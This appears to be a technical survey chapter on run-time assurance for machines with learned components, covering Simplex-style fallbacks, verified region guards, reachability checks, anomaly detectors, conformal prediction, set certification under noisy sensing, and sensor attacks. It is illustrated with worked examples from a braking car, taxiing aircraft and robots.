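If a requirement fails this test, the designer can look for a stricter one that passes. The car cannot make its driver answer within ten seconds, but it can brake to a halt if no answer comes in that time. At a constant 20 m/s, it covers 200 m while it waits, and it then needs another 40 m to stop. It must therefore prompt the driver at least 240 m before the point it cannot handle alone, plus a margin for the interval between readings. A monitor that only reports late answers would work at any distance.

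## What may justify an intervention: proof, simulation or anomaly detection

An enforcer has to act while it can still prevent harm, so it needs evidence that it will soon be too late. For the car and the obstacle, that evidence is an inequality between gap and speed. Designers seldom have such an inequality for a network that reads camera images, so they use proofs about parts of the network's input space, predictions of the machine's next few seconds, and scores that measure how unusual an input looks.

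The quality of the evidence matters most when the assurance layer does not intervene. A needless intervention usually causes delay or discomfort, but leaving the untrusted component in control is safe only if the evidence rules out harm until the next check.

### Proofs as run-time guards

Engineers can rarely prove a network correct for every input, but a proof for some inputs is still useful at run time. A guard checks whether the proof covers the current input. If it does, the system uses the network's output. Otherwise, it uses a fallback.

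Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, describe how to find such parts for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They started from 2,662,704 inputs with known correct advice and grouped nearby inputs that shared the same advice. Each group defined a region with a centre and a radius, and the tool Reluplex then tried to prove that the network gives the same advice everywhere in the region. It succeeded completely for 125 regions. For another 52, it could rule out only particular wrong answers. One of the proved statements is

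if |x − c|₁ ≤ 0.28, then the advice for x is "clear of conflict",

where c = (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) and |x − c|₁ is the sum of the differences in the five coordinates. A guard for this region needs very little computation. The input (0.25, 0.31, 0.28, 0.40, 0.33) is at a distance of 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.13, so the proof covers it. If the first coordinate rises to 0.45, the distance becomes 0.33 and the guard has to call the fallback.

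The 2018 paper proposes such guards but does not test any, and the number of regions doesn't show how often an aircraft in flight would be inside one. Verifiers can also leave some inputs unclassified. VeRAPAk, the tool in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026), sorts boxes of inputs into safe and unsafe until none remain or time runs out. A guard must treat any box that is still unknown as unsafe.

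A guard can also restrict the network's outputs. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. They left the network out of the analysis and allowed its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. Their algorithm works backwards from the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far, and finds the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft out of those states. The sequences can include wrong estimates. At the start, for example, three different estimates all make the controller steer straight ahead, so any of them is harmless.

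With three ranges for position and three for heading, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, and the monitor has only seven. With 101 ranges for position, the model has 92,709 states and the monitor has 301. A model checker confirmed that the monitored model never violates either safety property. Retraining the network does not affect this result, because the analysis never used the weights. The seven states of the small monitor match the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can safely reach, so the monitor in effect tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning from a known start. The proof does not cover gusts of wind, which can move a real aircraft without any command.

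Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, apply region guards to robots that run on large models. The large model interprets the camera image and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also reads simple sensors, such as an 11-beam laser scanner, and chooses the action. Only the small network needs verification. The analysis covers every list of numbers the large model could send, including any caused by hallucination.

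In four simulated set-ups, the analysis certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the small network's input space. Outside the certified region, a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones:

| Set-up | Certified share | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Actions replaced | Success without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% | 100%, 100% |
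| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.12% | 73.1%, 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 1.13% | 80.1%, 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.74% | 89.6%, 87.2% |

Even rare interventions can lower the success rate. With the off-the-shelf model, the shield replaced about one action in ninety, and the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. On a physical robot, the robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs with or without the shield. The collision rate was 27.8% without the shield, and there were no collisions in 18 runs with it. With so few runs, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

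Corsi and colleagues describe actions in the certified region as guaranteed safe, which overstates the certificate. Their tool tests random points in each region and aims for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. In the terms of the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), this is a probabilistic guarantee and not a worst-case one. Its practical value depends on where the robot spends its time. Let ρ be the unsafe share of the certified region, μ the certified share of the whole space, and d the highest density with which the robot visits any point (1 if it visits all parts equally). The paper proves that, with the stated confidence,

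violation rate ≤ ρ × d × μ.

For the indoor robot with the custom model, ρ = 0.005 and μ = 0.789, so the bound is 0.4% when d = 1. If the robot stays within a hundredth of the input space, d is at least 100 and the bound is at least 39%. The input space has 23 dimensions and a robot will visit only a tiny part of it, so the bound may be almost uninformative. For this robot, the absence of violations in the tests is better evidence than the theorem. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter procedure that uses sampling only to find regions that look safe, then requires a complete verifier, Marabou, to prove each one safe.

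A full proof guarantees that the network meets its specification for every input in the region. This guarantee protects the machine only if the sensor readings are correct, nobody has changed the weights since the proof, and the specification covers the danger. For example, a specification written in terms of a laser scanner's distances cannot include the rule that a robot should not put a glass near the edge of a table.

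### Bounding what happens next

Instead of classifying inputs in advance, an assurance layer can work out at run time where the machine could go from its current state. The simplest prediction is a simulation. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, argue that no finite number of simulated trajectories is enough to prove an aircraft safe, because simulators have errors and the surroundings are uncertain. The car shows why. Suppose its measured speed is 20 m/s, the obstacle is 44 m away, and the brakes act at once. A simulation with braking at 5 m/s² ends with the car 4 m short of the obstacle. But if the speed reading can be wrong by 0.5 m/s and the brakes deliver anything from 4.5 to 5.5 m/s², the longest possible stopping distance is

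20.5² / (2 × 4.5) = 46.7 m,

and the car may crash. More simulations might not reveal this. If engineers draw the speed and the braking rate at random from these ranges, about 8% of the combinations end in a collision. Twenty random simulations would still miss all of them 18% of the time.

One calculation is enough to find the bound here because higher speed and weaker brakes always lengthen the stopping distance. For most machines, the worst combination is not obvious, so reachability tools compute a set that contains every state the machine could reach under the stated uncertainty. The set may also include states the machine cannot reach, which causes needless interventions, but it includes every collision that the model allows.

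Black-Box Simplex uses such checks to make an untrusted fallback safe, an option that Hobbs and colleagues also allow. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, designed it for machines whose fallback controller is as hard to verify as the main one. A trusted decision module always holds a stored plan, and each step runs as follows:

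1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller, also untrusted, extends this command into a full plan. The plan ends with something that the machine can do for ever, such as standing still.
3. The decision module checks the whole plan. If the machine would stay safe throughout and ever after, the new plan replaces the stored one.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan.

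If the new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the old plan, which has already passed. The stored plan is therefore safe at every step, by the same kind of induction as in the standard Simplex proof. The theorem requires a safe plan at the start and a decision module that never accepts an unsafe one. That module needs an accurate model of the machine and must account for every possible disturbance.

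Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture on simulated F-16s that start on a circle and all fly towards its centre. The fallback used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, which has mostly been analysed for encounters between two aircraft. A near mid-air collision is a horizontal separation below 500 feet, and the decision module required 1,500 feet.

- With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart.
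- With four, both systems were safe. The networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart and Black-Box Simplex 1,600, so its aircraft strayed less from their routes.
- With fifteen, the networks alone allowed a collision. Black-Box Simplex kept a separation of 1,500.5 feet.

These are strong results for an architecture with two unreliable controllers, but the decision module simulated only one future for each plan, without wind or sensor error. With fifteen aircraft, the extra separation was half a foot, too little to allow for much wind, although another 1,000 feet remained before a near collision. Bounding all possible futures would be much harder. The fifteen-aircraft model has 240 variables, and Mehmood and colleagues think a leading reachability tool is unlikely to scale to it.

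In the simpler example, seven robots crossing a circle, computing the bounds took only about 1.5 milliseconds with uncertain sensors and 2 milliseconds with a disturbance at every step. The example also shows how a decision module can accept an unsafe plan. The robots must stay 1.7 units apart, but for the time after a plan ends, the module checks only that their straight-line paths do not cross. Two robots passing in opposite directions on parallel lines one unit apart would satisfy this check but come too close. No such case appears in the reported runs, but the safety theorem does not apply to a module that could accept one.

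Other designs change when part of the computation is done. Baheri and colleagues propose calculating 5- to 20-second reachable sets before the flight and storing them in lookup tables, because the calculation is too slow to do in the air. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) instead moves verification to run time. Its certificates are functions similar to barrier functions, represented as neural networks. The monitor checks a certificate only on the region the system could reach next, rather than proving it everywhere in advance. In a satellite-rendezvous study, the monitor could raise a warning before the satellite left the certified region.

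### Detecting unusual inputs

Engineers usually fit an anomaly detector to the network's training data. The detector scores each new input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. This method requires neither a specification of correct outputs nor a model of the machine.

Some detectors measure how far an image lies from the training images, for instance in brightness. Others use activation patterns inside the network. A box monitor, for example, records the lowest and highest value of each internal feature over the training data and rejects an input if any feature falls outside its range. Uncertainty scores use the confidence the network outputs or the disagreement among several networks trained for the same task.

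Many of these methods aim to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs not drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this is the wrong target. Such a detector may needlessly reject unfamiliar inputs that the network would handle correctly, and it will miss any errors the network makes on familiar ones. The image classifier in their study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

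The boundary of the distribution is also unclear. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. The data do not determine at which step the images stop being in distribution. Whether the classifier is right, however, is well defined, and engineers can check it for any labelled image.

To measure the consequences, they simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every out-of-distribution input and accepts all others. They could do this exactly because they knew where each test image came from. They tested two networks on 27 datasets, giving 54 scenarios. The easiest 18 included images of objects that the network had no label for, so every answer about them was wrong. In most of these scenarios, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also failed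 on some ordinary test images. The detector did worse on distorted images and on images altered to deceive the network. A better out-of-distribution detector cannot fix this, because the simulated one already made no mistakes at its own task.

This argument has influenced later work. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs came from. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding the network's estimate when the internal features it normally relies on are missing. These features can be missing even when the image looks normal and the output is confident.

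In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (April 2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues trained a small network to find the runway in images of a landing approach. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images, which showed 79 runways it had not seen. They then added three simple monitors. The first checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the intended approach path. The second compares four image properties, including brightness, with those of the training images. The third is a box monitor on the network's internal features.

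For comparison, the last column of the table gives the errors that would remain if the system rejected the same number of images at random. This comparison is not in the paper. All figures are shares of all test images.

| Monitor | Errors left | Correct results rejected | Errors left by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 15.6% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
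| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| Internal features | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 12.0% |

The combined monitors halve the number of errors, but most of the improvement comes from rejecting 41% of the images. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accept. Only the monitor of internal features clearly beats chance on its own. The position monitor has another justification, because engineers may not want the network to act outside its intended conditions even when it happens to be right.

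On distorted images, the monitor of image properties often removed every error, but it also rejected many images, including 99.8% of those with light random noise. The monitor of internal features caught less than 6% of the errors under heavy noise, presumably because the noise disturbed the features it relies on. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems. Their detectors are deliberately simple, so the results do not show how well better ones could perform. Still, the evidence for these detectors consists of error rates measured on a particular set of images, which guarantee nothing about the next input.

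### False alarms per hour

Error rates that look small for single images can be unworkable in service. A camera that delivers 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor raises

36,000 × 0.01 = 360

false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. If each one made the car brake, nobody would use it. To get down to one false alarm an hour, the rate per frame would have to be below 0.003%.

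If one frame an hour shows a real danger and the detector never misses it, only one alarm in 361 is real. A human supervisor would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and an automatic fallback would be in control for much of the journey.

A common remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms on different frames were independent, three in a row would start on about one frame in a million, or once in 28 hours. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a shadow that confuses the detector for five seconds sets off fifty alarms in a row, and the rule doesn't help. Waiting for three alarms also delays the response to real dangers by two frames, during which a car at 20 m/s covers another 4 m. A designer therefore has to measure false alarms on continuous recordings, because test sets of separate images can't show how often they occur in a row.

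### Conformal prediction

The threshold also needs a justification. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a threshold with a stated error rate, without assuming anything about how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

Suppose engineers record 99 runs of the car and note, for each run, the largest error in the network's estimate of the gap at any moment. This number is the run's score. They accept an error level α of 5%. With n = 99 calibration runs, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

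k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95,

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 95th smallest score is 1.5 m, the method predicts that the error will stay within 1.5 m throughout the next run, with a probability of at least 95%. The switching rule can then add 1.5 m to its required gap.

The proof uses the rank of the new run's score among all 100 scores, counting the 99 old ones. If the new run is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest old score only if it ranks between 96 and 100, which has a probability of 5%.

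All ranks are equally likely if the 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. The example uses one score for each whole run because scores from independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, whereas scores from consecutive video frames are not.

The alarm's guarantee depends on which runs the engineers calibrate on. If the score measures how unusual a run looks and all 99 calibration runs went well, the threshold limits false alarms to 5% of good runs but does not limit missed failures. To limit those, the engineers need 99 runs that ended in failure and must set the alarm at the fifth smallest of their scores. Such runs are hard to collect outside a simulator, and simulated failures have to be exchangeable with real ones for the limit to hold.

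The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets and over operating conditions. For any particular set of 99 runs, the true error rate usually lies between about 2% and 10%. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's error rate relative to an operational profile, which gives the probability of each input in service. If 90% of runs take place in daylight and 10% at dusk, a threshold that holds for 99% of daylight runs and 59% of dusk runs meets the 95% target exactly. If the car then starts to drive only at dusk, it exceeds the threshold in 41% of its runs.

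Changing the component can similarly void the guarantee. The 99 scores describe the errors of one version of the network. A retrained version may be better on average and still make larger errors in some runs, so its score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. The same problem can arise with a component that learns in service, because it changes from run to run. Even with fixed weights, adding the fallback can break exchangeability, because interventions lead the car into situations that did not occur in the calibration runs. Engineers can restore the guarantee by recording new runs of the complete system after each change, which the Simplex proof does not require.

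Dario and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor can easily reject more new images than its thresholds were set to reject. Their monitor has a lower and an upper limit for each of four image properties. If each limit excludes the most extreme 1% of the training images, as in their example, the monitor should reject at most about 8% of similar images. It rejected 19.1% of the test images, which showed other runways.

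Zheng and colleagues warn that calibration does not turn empirical thresholds into formal guarantees. Conformal prediction is a partial exception because it comes with a theorem, but the theorem relies on an assumption about future runs that no calibration set can prove.

### Tests that would settle the matter

A statistical trigger does not invalidate a proof if it can only add interventions. If the car obeys the proved switching rule, an anomaly detector may make it brake earlier, but a missed anomaly does not affect the guarantee. It remains unclear how far engineers can rely on a statistical trigger where no proved rule exists.

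Detection scores on separate images do not show whether an anomaly detector's interventions prevent accidents. A better experiment would run the complete machine on the same routes with the detector triggering interventions, with no interventions, and with interventions triggered equally often at random. It would count the accidents in each case, including those that interventions cause. If the detector did no better than the random trigger, any benefit would come from driving less with the network rather than from the detector's choice of when to intervene.

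The guarantee also needs to be tested when the network or its environment changes. Engineers could fix a threshold at the 5% level, retrain the network, run the machine in new places and weather, and measure how often new runs exceed the threshold. If the rate stayed near 5% over many such changes, exchangeability would be a reasonable working assumption for that kind of machine. If it rose to 20% after an ordinary update, engineers would have to recalibrate after every update.

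Showing that failures are very rare takes many runs. When n independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one run in a thousand ends in an accident therefore takes about 3,000 accident-free runs, which is feasible for a warehouse robot. Showing the same for one in a million takes about three million, all with the same version of the component. Conformal prediction also needs at least 999,999 calibration runs for an error level of one in a million.

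## Whether the guarantee survives imperfect sensing and a component that keeps trying

The Simplex proof still holds however the untrusted component is retrained, but it assumes that the monitor has accurate information about the machine's state and that its safety check is always right. Real sensors have errors, and for many actions engineers have only a statistical test of safety. Learned components also often make more than one proposal. A planner may generate fifty candidate routes, or submit a new route each time the assurance layer rejects one.

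*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* examines whether safety can still depend on the assurance layer alone when sensing is imperfect and the component keeps retrying. Retries are harmless if the layer certifies actions in the right way. Poor sensing is a harder problem because it limits how often any layer can allow a safe action.

### Repeated tries against a 5% test

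In the paper's opening example, the layer tests each proposed action separately, and the test wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time. Suppose that every available action is unsafe, that each test uses its own noisy measurement, and that the component submits one action after another until something passes. The chance that an unsafe action passes within k tries is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50. The component doesn't have to be malicious. Retrying after a rejection is enough, and many planners do it routinely.

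These figures assume that the tests err independently. If their errors never coincide, the chance of at least one error grows by 5% with each try, reaching 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. If all the tests use the same measurement and err together, the chance stays at 5%. Engineers who can cap the number of tries at 50 can keep the chance at or below 5%, however the errors are related, by tightening each test to an error level of 0.1%. If the component may retry without limit, no fixed error level above zero guarantees that 5% limit.

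### Certifying a whole set of actions

The paper's main theorem replaces the test of single actions with a guarantee about a set. An action is viable in a given state if it keeps the safety property true and leaves the fallback controller able to take over afterwards. Before each decision, the layer outputs a set Â of certified actions. The machine carries out a proposal if it is in Â, and otherwise the fallback takes over. For the worst possible component,

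P(the machine carries out a non-viable proposal) = P(Â contains a non-viable action).

The left side can't exceed the right, because the machine carries out only proposals that are in Â. It can't be smaller, because the worst component has access to the true state and proposes a non-viable action from Â whenever there is one. In the retry example with 10 candidates, Â contains an unsafe action 40% of the time, although each test errs only 5% of the time. The layer therefore has to limit the chance that Â contains any unsafe action.

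The switching rule for the car already does this. At 20 m/s with a gap of more than 42.8 m, every acceleration up to 2 m/s² is viable, so the rule certifies all of them together and the learned controller gains nothing by submitting another proposal.

The second half of the theorem covers a run of T checks:

P(violation) ≤ ᾱ₁ + … + ᾱ_T + η.

Here ᾱ_t is an upper limit on the chance that the certified set at check t contains a non-viable action, and η is the chance that the design-time argument fails, for instance because the brakes are weaker than the engineers assumed. The bound holds for every component, even one that has access to the true state and the sensor noise and selects actions to cause a crash. It also holds if someone replaces the component during the run. A worse component makes the fallback take over more often but doesn't change the bound.

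The sum can grow quickly. At ten checks a second, a risk of one in a million per check allows a violation probability of 36,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 3.6% per hour. A better method is to make one statistical claim for the whole run. The layer maintains a set of possible states that contains the true state at every check, with a probability of at least 1 − Γ. It then calculates the certified actions from this set by a fixed procedure that makes no random errors, and the bound becomes

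P(violation) ≤ Γ + η.

The claim about possible states must cover all the measured quantities jointly. If a state has 13 coordinates, each with its own 95% interval, and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are correct only 51% of the time. The claim must also hold however the component behaves, so conformal calibration on one component's runs is not enough by itself. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a similar warning about runs recorded without a blocking layer.

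### No bypass, and what the theorem leaves open

Like the Simplex proof, the bound requires that the component have no way around the layer. A component can get around it through the information it sends the layer, as well as through a direct connection to the actuators. For example, if the layer skips its check whenever the component reports high confidence, a component that always reports high confidence can take any action unchecked. But a component may safely suggest which certified actions the layer should consider, because its suggestions can only make the certified set smaller.

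The first half of the theorem is an equivalence. The layer limits the chance of carrying out a non-viable proposal, whatever the component, if and only if it certifies whole sets. The second half, the bound on violations, gives only sufficient conditions. Certified sets, a valid design-time argument and the absence of a bypass together ensure safety, but a system that lacks them may also be safe. For example, accelerating at a gap of 41 m is non-viable because braking from the next reading would no longer stop the car in time, but the car will not crash if the obstacle is a pedestrian who steps off the road.

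The paper distinguishes non-viable actions from violations, but not in its remark on bypasses. It states that if the component can bypass the layer with probability p, the violation probability is at least p times the component's rate of non-viable actions. That product is a lower bound on the probability of executing a non-viable action, and some non-viable actions may do no harm.

A test of single actions may also be good enough for a component that makes one proposal per check and never searches for the test's mistakes. The safety case would then rest partly on evidence about that component, and engineers would have to renew that evidence after retraining.

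### Two states that look alike

A set guarantee is useful only if the layer can certify enough actions to let the machine do its job. The paper's second theorem shows how sensing limits this. Take an action that is viable in state x but not in state x′, and define three quantities:

- α is the largest acceptable chance that, in state x′, the certified set contains a non-viable action.
- β is the chance that, in state x, the layer fails to certify the action although it is viable.
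- δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two states. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that x and x′ give to the same set of readings, so it is 0 if the readings never help and 1 if they always reveal the state.

In state x′, the layer may certify the action with a probability of at most α. Moving to state x can raise the probability of any decision based on the readings by at most δ. The layer therefore certifies the action in state x with a probability of at most α + δ. Since this probability is 1 − β,

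α + β + δ ≥ 1.

With a risk of α = 0.01 and a distinguishability of δ = 0.2, the layer can admit the safe action at most 21% of the time. To admit it 99% of the time at the same risk, the layer would need δ ≥ 0.98. This limit applies to any algorithm with the same readings, because the proof uses only the probabilities of the readings.

In the car example, suppose a single reading of the gap has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 m. Gaps of 43.5 m and 42 m then have a distinguishability δ of about 0.2. At 20 m/s, full acceleration is viable at 43.5 m but not at 42 m. If the layer may wrongly allow it at 42 m only 1% of the time, this δ limits it to allowing acceleration at 43.5 m at most 21% of the time. With this kind of noise, the best possible test achieves only 3.4%, because it must reject readings below about 49 m.

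More readings help if their errors are random and independent. For normally distributed noise in a linear sensor model, the paper's upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of readings. But if no sensor responds to the difference between the two states, δ stays at zero however many readings the layer takes.

Imperfect sensing also affects run-time verification that only reports. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes a monitor that receives only sensor output and estimates the risk of a hidden state from it. The monitor weights the risk of each possible state by the probability of that state given the trace of sensor readings. If a trace leaves an 80% chance of a state with 1% risk and a 20% chance of a state with 50% risk, the result is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10.8%. This may be the correct risk given the readings, but an operator can't tell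 from it which state the machine is in.

### Three ways to deal with the ambiguity

The inequality does not prevent safe operation with poor sensors. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance* gives three ways to handle states that the layer can't tell apart:

1. Engineers show at design time that the dangerous state cannot occur. On a closed track with obstacles only beyond a certain marker, for example, the layer can ignore the possibility of an obstacle before the marker.
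2. The layer certifies only actions that are viable in every state that the readings leave possible.
3. If no such action exists, the fallback controller takes over.

These are the only options if the layer must allow for the worst possible state, but a designer who accepts a small, stated risk has others.

The braking example uses the second and third options. Suppose the sensor's reading of the gap can be wrong by up to 3 m in either direction. A reading of g means that the true gap may be as small as g − 3, so full acceleration is viable in every possible state only if g − 3 is more than 42.8 m. The threshold for the reading is therefore

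42.8 + 3 = 45.8 m.

The extra margin ensures that the car stops in time, as it did with the 2 m error. But if the sensor reads 3 m too low, the fallback brakes at a true gap of 48.8 m, 6 m earlier than necessary.

The layer can intervene more gradually if it checks individual commands instead of the controller's full range. For a car at 20 m/s, the certified commands are as follows.

| Reading | Possible true gap | Certified commands |
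|---|---|---|
| 46 m | 43 to 49 m | Anything up to full acceleration |
| 45 m | 42 to 48 m | Holding the speed or braking |
| 43 m | 40 to 46 m | Full braking only |

At a reading of 45 m, holding the speed is viable whether the true gap is 42 m or 48 m, so the layer can allow it without a more precise measurement. At a reading of 43 m, the only certified command is the one the fallback would give. A better sensor would let the learned controller act more often, but the car is safe with either sensor as long as the error limit is correct.

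If 3 m were only the standard deviation of normally distributed noise, about one reading in six would overstate the gap by more than 3 m. Error in the measured speed requires a further margin. If the true speed could be up to 0.5 m/s higher than the reading of 20 m/s, the threshold rises from 45.8 m to 47.9 m.

Better sensors also have to measure the right things. Wan, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in a companion paper, *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, that measurements can distinguish two states perfectly and still never be enough to certify an action. For example, a range finder can distinguish a 60 m gap on a dry road from a 40 m gap on a wet one. But it can't certify that a car at 20 m/s may continue when the gap is 60 m, because the road may be wet, in which case the car would need 67 m to stop. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because the range finder doesn't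 measure the road's grip.

Wan and colleagues consider a case where a safety limit applies to a weighted sum of two unknown quantities, with weights of 0.866 and 0.5. The best design for telling apart two states that differ in the direction of these weights takes every reading from the first quantity. The layer can then never certify an action under this limit, because the second quantity could have any value. The best design for certification uses about 63% of the readings on the first quantity and 37% on the second. When several limits apply, the certification design puts more emphasis on those with the least remaining margin.

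### The Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration

Engineers can reduce their dependence on one sensor by using several kinds of monitor. Collins Aerospace did this in the taxiing demonstration mentioned earlier, which used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and received funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Three conventional monitors checked the network by estimating how far the aircraft was from the centre line:

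- The GPS monitor added up the aircraft's velocity over time. It was the preferred source.
- The vision monitor found the centre line with conventional edge and pattern detection. The system used it when GPS was unavailable or had the larger error.
- The inertial monitor added up measured accelerations. The system used it when neither of the other two was available.

A fourth monitor checked whether the network's current input resembled its training data, to help the system recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. The slowdown and halt commands depended on where the aircraft would stop if it braked, so the system could act before the aircraft left the safe area.

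Besides the network trained only on morning images, the engineers tested one trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), the conference paper on the demonstration, concludes that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the learned component. The runs support this for the defects the engineers introduced. But Cofer's results are qualitative, with no counts of prevented failures, missed failures or unnecessary stops, so they can't be used to estimate how reliable the system would be in service.

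The three position monitors also use different methods but are not fully independent. The vision monitor's estimate resets the position in the GPS monitor, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. If old paint on the runway causes an error in the vision monitor's estimate just before a reset, the reset copies the error into the GPS monitor. The error may then pass to the inertial monitor, in which case all three would agree on a wrong position.

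Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a follow-up demonstration of collision avoidance between aircraft. A run-time layer predicts the outcomes of a neural network's plan and a backup plan, then selects one. The tests included an intentionally defective network and a moving storm cell. In the published diagram, the layer evaluates both plans against the same predicted path of the other aircraft, so a wrong prediction could make both plans look safe.

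### Shared faults

In this case, the check and the component it checks would fail for the same reason. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) warns that this can happen when a planner and a safety monitor share a state estimate, as with the shared vision system discussed earlier.

Even a small overlap matters. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error on one taxi run in a thousand, and the monitor misses one dangerous error in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, both happen on one run in a million. Now suppose that 1% of the network's dangerous errors come from glare that also blinds the monitor. The chance that both fail is then

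0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011,

or about eleven runs in a million. Glare causes ten of the eleven, so a better monitor that still fails in glare would hardly improve the total. Separate tests of the network and the monitor would not reveal the overlap. Engineers need to test both under the same conditions and count how often they fail together.

Cross-checks within one sensor's data can detect some faults. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts the integrity check for GPS signals to features that a network finds in an image of a runway. Such a check can expose a feature that is inconsistent with the others, but not an error that affects all of them consistently, as when the camera has shifted in its mounting.

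### Sensors and networks under attack

An attacker can choose sensor errors that defeat the monitor. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) notes that an attack on a sensor may switch off a safety filter without triggering an anomaly detector. The paper derives limits on the estimation error that such an attack can cause, so engineers can check in advance whether the filter's margin is large enough.

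If an attacker can report any value on some channels, the number of uncompromised channels matters more than the margin. Suppose two range sensors report gaps of 50 m and 40 m, and an attacker may control one of them. The readings don't show which is false. With a third accurate sensor, the two uncompromised sensors agree and outvote the compromised one.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a general version for learned controllers in mobile phone networks, where the monitor relies partly on measurements from handsets. If an attacker controls q channels, the channels left after removing any 2q must still determine the safety-relevant quantity. The number is 2q because the attacker can falsify q channels so that the readings also fit a different state in which another q channels are false. When the measurements have no noise, this condition is sufficient for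 a monitor that intervenes only after the state has left its normal region. It is also necessary if the untrusted controller can drive the system into the states that the attack hides.

The proof also shows what a monitor can do when the condition fails. In a simulated network of six cells, the attacker controlled two of eight channels, one more than the system could tolerate. A monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation of the readings never switched to the fallback, and the load reached 52.9, when it was supposed to stay below 1. Another monitor considered every state consistent with the readings, as the car's layer does with its 3 m error. It switched at step 13 and kept the load at or below 0.58. But the attacker can still disable the learned controller at will, by driving the load towards the limit so that this monitor switches to the fallback.

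Trusted measurements help more than additional vulnerable ones. With three counters that the attacker could not falsify inside the base stations, the tolerable number of false channels rose from two to six. Those counters were enough to determine the state, so all the handset channels could be false at once.

Attacks on images work differently, because a tiny change to every pixel can produce a large error in a network's estimate. Recent safety filters that allow for bounded estimation errors all adjust the safety condition to cover the difference between the estimate and the true state, according to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026). To do so, they need a limit on that difference. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, calculate one for each image while the system runs:

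1. The filter assumes that the attacker has changed each pixel value by at most ε.
2. A verification tool calculates limits on the network's output for every image within that range.
3. The filter widens these limits by the network's largest error on unaltered images. The result is a box that contains the true state.
4. If the proposed command keeps the machine safe from every state in the box, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, it chooses the command with the best worst-case outcome.

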